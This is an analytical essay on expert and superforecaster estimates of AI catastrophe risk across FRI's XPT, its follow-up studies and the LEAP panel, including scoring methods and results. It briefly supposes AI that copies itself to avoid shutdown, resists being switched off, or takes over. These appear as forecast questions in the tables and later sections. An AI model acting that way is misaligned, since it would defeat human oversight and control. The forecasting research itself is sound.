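Karger and colleagues assume that forecasters know only their own reading of the evidence and have no reason to expect other people's to be higher or lower, so t equals m and the best report is the honest one. But a forecaster who believes 5% and expects the others to say 1% should report 3% if the two weights are equal, and 2% if the prize matters three times as much. A bigger prize makes people work harder, but it also moves dissenters' reports further from their beliefs. XPT participants had argued for months and seen other teams' conclusions, so they knew that many people disagreed with them,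 and it was therefore right to ask for their own beliefs separately.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and Monrad propose using large teams to address this. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. That calculation is too generous, because one person finding the article doesn't move the team's median. That person would have to convince many teammates, which can be hard, as the XPT showed.

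People may also learn to cheat. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers played a related game for many rounds. Workers rewarded for agreement soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than the truth, while workers paid a flat fee were more honest. The game made cheating unusually easy, and honesty took no effort, so the flat fee had an advantage it wouldn't have in a difficult forecasting task. Still, the result suggests that rewarding agreement can be worse than not rewarding it.

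### How well it works on questions with answers

To test reciprocal scoring, Karger and colleagues used questions that would resolve within a month. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. In one group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcomes would each win $100. In another, the same prizes would go to those who came closest to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. A control group had five prizes awarded by lottery.

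Both groups with an incentive to be accurate did better than the control group. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the group scored against outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored against superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the group scored against outcomes did slightly better, and chance alone would produce such a difference only about 3% of the time.

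This is good evidence that predicting experts' answers can motivate people as well as predicting events does. But Lehmann points out that participants were trying to match people they probably considered better forecasters than themselves, which gave them an unusually strong reason to look for the truth. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on what actually happened. For extinction by 2100, nobody on either side has such a prize as an incentive to forecast honestly.

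The experiment also tests the effect of an incentive, while FRI's use of reciprocal scores depends on whether the people who best predict their colleagues also best predict the world. If they do, their views on AI deserve extra weight, but comparing average accuracy under different prizes can't show whether they do. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues say that the two kinds of forecast are highly correlated, at least in the short run, and cite work by Atanasov and Himmelstein in which scores based on other people's judgments helped to identify talented forecasters. Hadshar accepts the link for short-range questions but says it is unclear whether it extends to long-range ones.

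A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, Karger, Monrad and their co-authors asked two teams of experienced forecasters how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. The teams worked separately for two weeks and ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the real figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the country had recorded almost 317,000 by 29 September.

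The ranking may still have been useful, since forecasters can underestimate an epidemic and still correctly judge which policies would help most. Later research also found that banning large gatherings did comparatively little, as the teams had judged, but it found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. In an anonymous survey, seven of 19 participants admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact beliefs. They estimated that the reports differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average, but these teams had no reason to expect a disagreement as large as the one about AI.

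Lehmann calls the results for reciprocal scoring very promising, but concludes that the evidence for this family of methods is too limited to recommend using them yet in science, policy or business. That seems right for decisions that depend on the score. FRI took a smaller risk by using reciprocal scoring as one source of information about its participants.

### Scoring questions and arguments

In a 2022 report, Karger and colleagues propose that teams use reciprocal scoring for distant forecasts and also to judge which warning signs are worth watching, which explanations are convincing and which policies would reduce the danger.

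To find good warning signs, forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe twice, first assuming some earlier event happens and then assuming it doesn't. The report divides the gap between the two average answers by the typical spread among forecasters. Suppose they give an AI catastrophe, on average, a 12% chance if AI passes a hard programming test by 2030 and a 2% chance if it doesn't, with a spread of five percentage points in each case. The ratio is 10 / 5 = 2. It should be close to zero for a useless sign, such as the report's own example of whether the Red Sox will win the World Series.

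A high ratio shows that forecasters think an event matters, but they could all be mistaken. The test would also reject some good questions about AI. If worried people think that an AI passing a programming test makes catastrophe much more likely and sceptics think it makes no difference, their answers will vary widely and the ratio will be low, even though the two sides disagree about how much the event matters.

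Explanations would earn points for making readers' forecasts more accurate. If an argument persuades someone to raise their forecast from 40% to 60% and the event happens, their Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.16, so the argument earns 0.20. If the event doesn't happen, the argument loses 0.20. This rule works very well for near-term questions because persuasive but bad arguments lose points. But it can't be used to score arguments about extinction by 2100, so the central debate of the XPT had no such check on whether arguments were helpful or merely persuasive.

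### The best guessers were less worried

Within both groups, participants with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. Hadshar compares the median AI forecasts of all participants with those of the fifth who had the highest reciprocal scores, who included 16 superforecasters and five AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Group | Everyone | Top fifth at predicting others |
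|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 12% | 3% |

Among the top scorers, the experts' median estimate of extinction risk was less than three times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times among all participants. The five top-scoring experts' median was even lower than that of superforecasters as a whole. If reciprocal scores measure good judgment, this is a serious point in the sceptics' favour. But a median of five is the middle person's answer, so replacing one or two experts could have changed it a great deal.

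The superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than the experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may know each other's habits, since they are a small community that has spent years discussing forecasts. That would explain their higher scores even if they had no special insight into AI.

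Within each group, less worried people scored better. Familiarity explains this less easily than the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. Suppose everyone guesses the superforecasters' median by halving their own estimate. Someone whose estimate is 1% would guess 0.5%, close to the actual median of 0.38%, while someone whose estimate is 20% would guess 10%. The less worried person scores better because the median happened to be low, whatever the real danger is.

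The scoring may magnify this effect. Because the median is so close to zero, a guess can be much further above it than below it. Under the squared penalty from the 2021 paper, when the median is 0.38%, a guess of zero gets a penalty of 0.000014, while a guess of 10% gets 0.0093, more than 600 times as much. A better test would score superforecasters only on how well they predicted experts, and experts only on how well they predicted superforecasters, and would compare people whose own estimates were similar.

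Reciprocal scores would deserve more weight if they also identified people who were right about events several years away. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the questions that resolve in 2030 will let the institute compare short-run with medium-run accuracy. Even that comparison will cover only the first eight of the 78 years between the tournament and 2100.

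### Does distance make people bolder?

Karger and colleagues suggest in their 2025 journal article that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future because "the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded".

The organisers had this explanation before they saw the results. Their 2022 report, published about three months before the tournament began, cites work in which Tetlock found that delayed feedback leads to bolder forecasts based on theory. The effect was strongest among "hedgehogs", his name for experts who explain events through one big idea. The XPT result fits that pattern, but it is equally consistent with worried people simply expecting AI to become dangerous later.

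The timing of the experts' forecasts supports the simpler explanation. The AI experts' median forecasts put the chance of extinction at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. Treated as one person's forecasts, these medians imply an average risk of 0.054 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.038 points a year afterwards. If the experts had given higher risks only because the dates were further away, the yearly risk would probably have kept rising. Instead, it is highest between 2030 and 2050, the period that includes their median date for advanced AI, 2046. However, these medians cover all the AI experts, and the most worried participants' forecasts may have followed a different pattern.

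The superforecasters' estimate of yearly risk rises from 0.0015 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 to 0.007 percentage points afterwards. This would be poor evidence that they placed the risk at later dates to avoid being checked, since they expected advanced AI around 2060. The worried participants deserve the same benefit of the doubt.

A low forecast of extinction is less likely to embarrass the forecaster than a high one, so anyone worried mainly about embarrassment has a reason to give a low number. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to criticise the superforecasters for saying 0.38%. If it survives, the people who said 3% should look only slightly worse, because survival is just 1.03 times as likely (0.9962 / 0.97) on the superforecasters' figure. But the public might mock the people who said 3% far more than that ratio justifies.

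Forecasts of catastrophe, whether high or low, are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, because most people could survive a catastrophe. If AI killed a tenth of humanity by 2100, the result would favour the experts' 12% over the superforecasters' 2.13% by a factor of 5.6. If it didn't, the result would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.1. But few participants on either side will be alive in 2100 to face any damage to their reputations.

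The worried participants also overestimated how worried others were, which is harder to explain by timing. They may have expected their arguments to persuade more people, or assumed that others shared their views. Either way, they misjudged something they had months to observe, which is a mild reason to trust their judgment less.

The forecasters who gave high numbers overestimated how worried others were. This is also a reason to think they were sincere, because one would expect it from people who believed their own numbers. The 2022 report predicted that people who saw a threat as imminent would be the most willing to overstate it and then deny having done so. But someone who privately believed 1% and announced 20% for effect would know that the 20% was exaggerated, and should have guessed low when rewarded for guessing other people's answers.

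FRI could test the journal article's explanation directly by asking everyone about the same date, 2100, and telling a randomly chosen half that a panel would publicly review their reasoning within a year. If only the worried people in that half gave less extreme forecasts, the explanation would look much stronger. If the sceptics' forecasts also rose, that would suggest the distant date had let both groups give more extreme forecasts.

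### A vote mistaken for a probability

In 2025, FRI made a mistake with a similar question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer by itself. FRI asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality.

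The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which FRI first reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen. A reader objected that the question asked only which scenario would be the closest match, so panellists could choose "rapid" even if some of the achievements hadn't happened. The reader also argued that the answers were predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

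Two experts can both answer 23% while holding very different beliefs. One might be sure that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The other might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expect no votes for "rapid". The second expert will answer 23% if they report the average share of votes they expect, but zero if they report the most likely share.

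FRI accepted the criticism and corrected its report and online announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. An automatically generated summary in the comments under the announcement still gave the figure as a 23% chance.

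## What the first 38 resolved questions showed

By mid-2025, FRI could check the forecasts on 38 of the XPT's questions against what had happened. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate participants were about as worried about 2100 as the others.

### How FRI compared the forecasts

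The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions in the tournament. Participants saw only 59, so the institute apparently treats each date as a separate question. The 38 are the ones that resolved first. The institute didn't choose them for their bearing on human survival, and they cover AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

FRI compared participants with a sample of educated members of the public and with two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. It expresses the differences in scores as standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average does better than about 84% of people.

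### Four surprises about AI

Three of the AI questions were about the best scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a test of reading comprehension on long passages). The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
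|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The experts were also wrong, but by less. If each figure is the chance a group gave to a result at least that good, an unbiased forecaster should average about 50%. On four independent questions, such a forecaster would average 24.6% or less about 4% of the time, and 9.7% or less about once in a thousand. On the Olympiad, the experts were about as sceptical as Paul Christiano, who gave 8%.

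XPT participants could have anticipated the MMLU result. According to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, an earlier group of forecasters had predicted the best score on 30 June 2022, and the actual score of 67.5% fell well outside the range they expected. The XPT had just begun, and its participants had four more months to change their forecasts.

Some forecasters did learn from earlier surprises. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, quotes a team that cited the field's record of "reaching milestones faster than expected". Others answered that this gave too much weight to a year or two of impressive models, when people had been making over-optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years. They also suspected that experts are usually too optimistic about their own field, and that Metaculus forecasts share this bias. On these four questions, the recent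 surprises turned out to be more predictive than the longer record of over-optimism.

These four results are too few to show that forecasters always underestimate AI, especially when they have so much in common. An analysis published by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving found no bias in either direction when it pooled all the questions from a Metaculus tournament on AI progress.

### Why the evidence is weaker than 65 to 1

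Someone who trusted the two groups equally on AI progress, and treated the four results as independent, could multiply the ratios in the table:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

They would then trust the experts 65 times as much as the superforecasters. But the four results aren't independent, because large language models produced them all. A model that gets better at reasoning tends to get better at school exams, competition problems and difficult passages together, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong.

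Suppose, as an extreme case, that both groups thought language models would either improve quickly and reach all four results, or improve slowly and reach none. If superforecasters gave quick improvement a 10% chance and experts gave it 25%, the ratio for all four results together would be 25 / 10, or 2.5. After the first result, everyone would know that models were improving quickly, so the other three would add no information. The real ratio is between 2.5 and 65, and probably much closer to 2.5.

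The Olympiad result also has a selection problem. FRI asked participants for the year in which an AI would win gold, so the question could resolve by 2025 only if an AI had won. If none had, FRI would have left the question out of the 38. A year without a gold medal would have favored the superforecasters slightly, by a factor of 0.977 / 0.914, or 1.07, but their score would not have included it. Without the Olympiad, the product of the ratios falls from 65 to 17.

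The experts' figures may also rest on very few people. Hadshar reports that only five AI experts answered one other AI question, and only nine answered another. If the benchmark questions attracted similar numbers, one or two unusually bold experts could have made the whole group look better.

Even with these caveats, the result favours the AI experts on the speed of AI progress. One common reason for trusting the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% was that superforecasters would be less easily carried away by hype. The result weakens that reason, because people who discounted the hype did worse on these questions.

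### Equal accuracy across all subjects

The experts' greater optimism about technology made their climate forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes, about 32 times as much, and experts had expected 600,000, about 60 times as much.

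In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which fits the superforecasters' suspicion that experts are too optimistic about their own subject. The suspicion was correct for hydrogen and carbon capture, but AI progressed faster than even the experts expected, so their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters'. Someone who knew only that experts are optimistic could not have predicted in which field the suspicion would be wrong.

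Across the 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. The public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. So the tournament's forecasters have some skill that ordinary educated people lack, at least on questions like these.

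A typical participant didn't beat either of the mechanical rules, which were to assume no change or to extend the trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts, because people's errors partly cancelled out. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

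The success of the no-change rule is no reason for comfort about AI, because the rule would have missed all four of the AI results. It would also give human extinction a probability of zero every year, and its score would be perfect until extinction happened. Good scores on rare events that did not happen may reflect sound judgment, or only a habit of predicting no change.

### Accuracy and fear were unrelated

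FRI had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. It divided the participants into four equal groups, from least to most accurate, and compared the groups' median estimates of several risks by 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each estimate, and found that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. FRI concludes that short-run accuracy gives "limited evidence" so far about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

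Given this result, neither sceptics nor people worried about AI can claim that the tournament's best forecasters agreed with them. The result also weakens the sceptics' evidence from reciprocal scoring. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, but if that was because they had better judgment about the world, the participants who best predicted real events should probably have given lower estimates too.

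However, a correlation near zero doesn't mean that skill at forecasting is useless for judging AI risk. Luck strongly affects a score based on 38 questions, and FRI had assigned each participant only some of the tournament's shorter-run questions. Suppose luck accounts for three-quarters of the differences in people's scores. The correlation that FRI would expect to see is then the true one multiplied by the square root of the remaining quarter:

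observed correlation = true correlation × √0.25

A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and low estimates of risk would show up as only 0.15. With 150 participants, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.16 to be statistically significant, so FRI would miss a moderate link like this one about half the time. The test could still rule out a very strong link.

The participants were also more alike in skill than people in general, since FRI had recruited superforecasters and experts. Height matters a great deal in who becomes a professional basketball player, but it is a poor guide to which professionals score the most points.

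The long-run estimates were noisy as well. In the survey that FRI ran after the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure can't be lower than the first, because any year before 2070 is also before 2100. Superforecasters made the same mistake to a smaller degree, giving 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100. If people's answers about growth depend this much on how FRI phrased the question, their answers about extinction may be unstable too, which would make any real correlation harder to find.

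The biggest limitation is that few of the 38 questions were about AI. Someone can be excellent at forecasting the price of hydrogen without knowing anything about whether an AI would resist being switched off. In the four AI results, the group that was more worried about AI forecast its progress better, which is the opposite of the overall correlation. But the two groups also differed in many other ways, including how much they knew about AI.

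Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants also made unremarkable forecasts about the next few years. If the worried participants and the sceptics made similar predictions for 2024, they would get similar scores, regardless of how skilled either side was.

### A larger test with only AI questions

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* avoided the problem of irrelevant subjects by covering 421 people's forecasts of AI progress over a single year. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For forecasts on five benchmarks, people who expected such machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 and those who expected them later averaged +0.059, where higher is better. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and a difference between the groups at least this large would often arise by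 chance (p = 0.39).

So even a test consisting only of AI questions couldn't separate people with short timelines from people with longer ones. Epoch AI offers a good explanation. People may expect powerful AI to take decades because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of what matters, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, holds roughly this view. He and someone who expects powerful AI by 2031 could make identical forecasts about next year's scores.

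The survey's median forecasts for two difficult benchmarks were almost exactly right, but its forecast for AI revenue was much too low. On FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a top score of 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the real figure was $30.4 billion. Although the forecasters mostly believed in rapid progress, they underestimated how quickly customers would pay for it.

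Epoch AI compared people by their timelines rather than their fear of catastrophe, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about risk. Few real sceptics also took part. The organisers recruited mainly through their own newsletter and posts on X, and three-quarters of respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

### Fast and slow forecasts meet their tests at different times

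A prediction of very fast progress can be proved wrong soon, but a correct prediction of slow progress may take decades to confirm. Suppose three people expect advanced AI in 2027, 2046 and 2060. If it hasn't arrived by 2028, the first was wrong and the other two have done equally well so far. If it arrives in 2027, the other two were both wrong. Either way, results from the first few years mainly help us compare the person with the shortest timeline to everyone else.

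The XPT's two groups are like the second and third people. The median date for an advanced AI system was 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters. Hadshar also gives the range that each group thought 90% likely to contain the date, which was 2029 to 2100 for the AI experts and 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters. An arrival before 2029 would therefore surprise both groups, one between 2029 and 2034 would surprise only the superforecasters, and one between 2035 and 2100 would surprise neither.

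The definition requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. One team pointed out that developers might not prioritize winning the game. An AI could therefore be able to meet the definition for some time before anyone demonstrated it, which would make progress look slower than it was.

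### The questions due in 2030

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Participants last changed their answers on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results will test only what they believed then.

The clearest disagreement is over whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the AI experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91). However, the 9% is the median of only five people's forecasts. The experts who answered, including specialists in other risks, gave 3% as a group, which would reduce the experts' advantage to 3 to 1. The outcome also depends on Bostrom's standards for AGI and his willingness to make a statement.

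For later dates, the two groups come much closer together.

| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9 |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 46% | 2.2 |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 1.2 |

Both groups thought AGI was likely by 2100, yet the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by then was about eight times the superforecasters'. Disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century can explain only a small part of that gap. The groups must disagree mainly about when AGI will arrive, how much it will change the world and what it will do. A statement from Bostrom in 2030 would bear directly only on the question of timing.

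Some of the economic questions may reveal more than exam scores because they are closer to the question of whether AI will transform society, which sharply divided the groups. Participants forecast how many people in rich countries would be working or looking for work in 2030, how much the United States would spend on computer research, and what share of its output would come from software and information services. Questions on which the groups agreed can't help to choose between them. For example, both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

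The 2030 results will also show whether the people with the best eight-year records are more or less worried about 2100. That would be a better test than the one in 2025, because it will cover more questions and allow more time for the two sides' expectations to diverge.

Superforecasters put the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.01%, and AI experts put it at 0.35%. If this doesn't happen, we will learn almost nothing about which group forecast the risk better, because the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome only 1.003 times the probability that the experts did.

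## Whether the gap held in later studies

Some readers of the XPT's results suspected that the two sides hadn't argued for long enough, or that nobody in the tournament had made the case for worry well. In April and May 2023, FRI brought 22 people together to find out. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) that after eight weeks the median "concerned" participant put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

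Those figures differ by a factor of 167, compared with about eight for extinction in the XPT. FRI picked people who disagreed, so the larger factor doesn't show that the gap had grown. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction when they took part in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to say more than 10%. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism movement.

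### Eight weeks of argument

FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls, both people had to summarise the other's view and look for evidence that would change their minds.

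The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of its members lowered their estimates and nobody raised one, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously. The sceptics hardly moved as a group. Their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2%, still below the concerned group's lowest estimate of 2.4%.

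Simple misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap, because in a survey afterwards each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. One reader noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned participants' argument that humanity survives only if many things go right. The sceptics had themselves made the reverse argument, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

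Suppose, with invented numbers, that extinction requires five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. The probability of extinction is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If survival requires five safeguards to hold, each with an 80% chance of doing so, the probability of extinction is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The way people set up the problem may affect their estimates as much as any fact they could look up.

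The disagreement was also not mainly about whether a few people could survive. FRI defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or yearly world output below $1 trillion for a million years. When it asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% and 1%.

### Evidence that would change their minds

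Participants and organisers thought of about 250 developments that might shift people's estimates, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of them resolving by 2030. Participants estimated the probability of each event and the probability of an existential catastrophe if that event happened. FRI calculated what their probability of catastrophe should be if the event didn't happen. The table shows the group medians for five of the questions.

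| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / doesn't | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
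| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The question about testers such as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI for dangerous abilities, was one of the best anyone found. A positive finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

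A much bigger change was always unlikely from the sceptics' point of view. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to later raising that estimate to 1% or more, because a higher chance would already put their current estimate above 0.1%. Each side can therefore expect the gap to close only if the other side changes its estimate.

The groups also differed over whose opinion mattered. Concerned participants would respond strongly to alignment researchers, while sceptics would respond to superforecasters. Alignment researchers study how to give AI the aims its developers intend. Relying on trusted colleagues is reasonable if they change their views only when they see new evidence, but it means each group was partly waiting for people like themselves to change their minds.

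Surprisingly, the sceptics thought AI was more likely to solve novel mathematics problems than the other group did. AI has since solved some of the most famous ones, but both groups' answers imply that this should barely change their views of the danger.

### 2045 or 2450

Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. Sceptics gave this a 90% chance and concerned participants gave it 88%. FRI then asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

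That difference of four centuries comes from different assumptions about how the world responds to new technology. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They expected some tasks to keep needing humans for a long time, and thought AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to do severe damage. Concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived on most continents.

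The two groups gave similar forecasts over a thousand years. Concerned participants put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being at 40%, and sceptics put it at 30%. Many sceptics also considered their own low estimates alarming, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because predicting a break with history takes a longer argument than saying it has never happened. Another thought this was probably right but said it doesn't make such arguments reliable. This reader argued that a long argument about the future is probably bad if it fails to persuade people chosen for their good predictions, especially when its believers get to feel that they are saving the world. But the habit of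 expecting slow change had also led superforecasters to underestimate AI in the XPT's first results, so their resistance to these arguments is weaker evidence here than it would be about an election.

### Good forecasters who were worried

Forecasters with strong records don't always give low estimates. In 2022, 11 members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that began as a team on a public forecasting site, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. They assumed that no other catastrophe would happen before AI became capable of a takeover. The group's three founders held three of the top four places on the site's leaderboard, with no superforecaster above them, and a few of its members are superforecasters.

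The individual answers behind the 25% ranged widely, from 3% to 91.5%. The group had recruited some members through friends, which tilted it towards effective altruism. The five forecasters who had not been heavily involved in that movement before joining gave a combined estimate of 14%, still far above any estimate the XPT's superforecasters gave about AI.

However, a takeover is a different outcome from the ones in the XPT, because AI could take control of the world without causing human extinction or killing a tenth of humanity. If AI then ran a booming economy, the takeover would not meet FRI's 2023 definition of an existential catastrophe either.

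The closest comparison is between forecasts of what would follow if AGI arrived by 2070, because Samotsvety and FRI's post-XPT survey defined AGI in nearly the same words. Samotsvety gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, while the XPT's superforecasters gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. Samotsvety's question was broader and had no deadline. The group also averaged its members' odds after dropping the highest and lowest, whereas FRI reported a median. It is still hard to explain a 38-fold gap with these differences, unless Samotsvety's members thought that most people would survive nearly all such catastrophes. People with excellent short-range forecasting records can evidently disagree about AI as much as experts and superforecasters do.

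### A larger panel

FRI's current survey, LEAP, is much broader than either earlier study. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three monthly waves, which began in June 2025. The panel includes 339 experts (76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers), 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

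In LEAP, experts earn $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000 for answering every survey, whatever their answers. FRI also offers prizes for accuracy under proper scoring rules, but it can't score forecasts for 2100 in time to reward them. LEAP's long-range forecasts of catastrophe therefore have the same weakness as the XPT's.

About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues gave the respondents with these ties less weight, and the results barely changed. This is reassuring about forecasts of AI progress, which the early waves mostly covered, but it doesn't show that the same adjustment would leave forecasts of catastrophe unchanged.

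In those waves, experts and superforecasters mostly agreed. When they disagreed, experts usually expected more progress, but superforecasters sometimes did. For example, superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to account for 45% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

### Superforecasters bring their dates forward

By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. In the XPT, superforecasters had expected an advanced AI system 14 years later than experts did.

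LEAP's definition of AGI is much stricter than the XPT's. It requires a commercial AI that beats nine in ten professionals at most of the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times what a human would cost. FRI also asked forecasters to assume, when giving a date, that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Both groups considered this 80% likely. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's forecasts, they imply a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%.

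Responses from people who answered the same question twice are better evidence that views really changed. In 2025 and again nine months later, in 2026, panellists rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale from 5 to 10, where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17.

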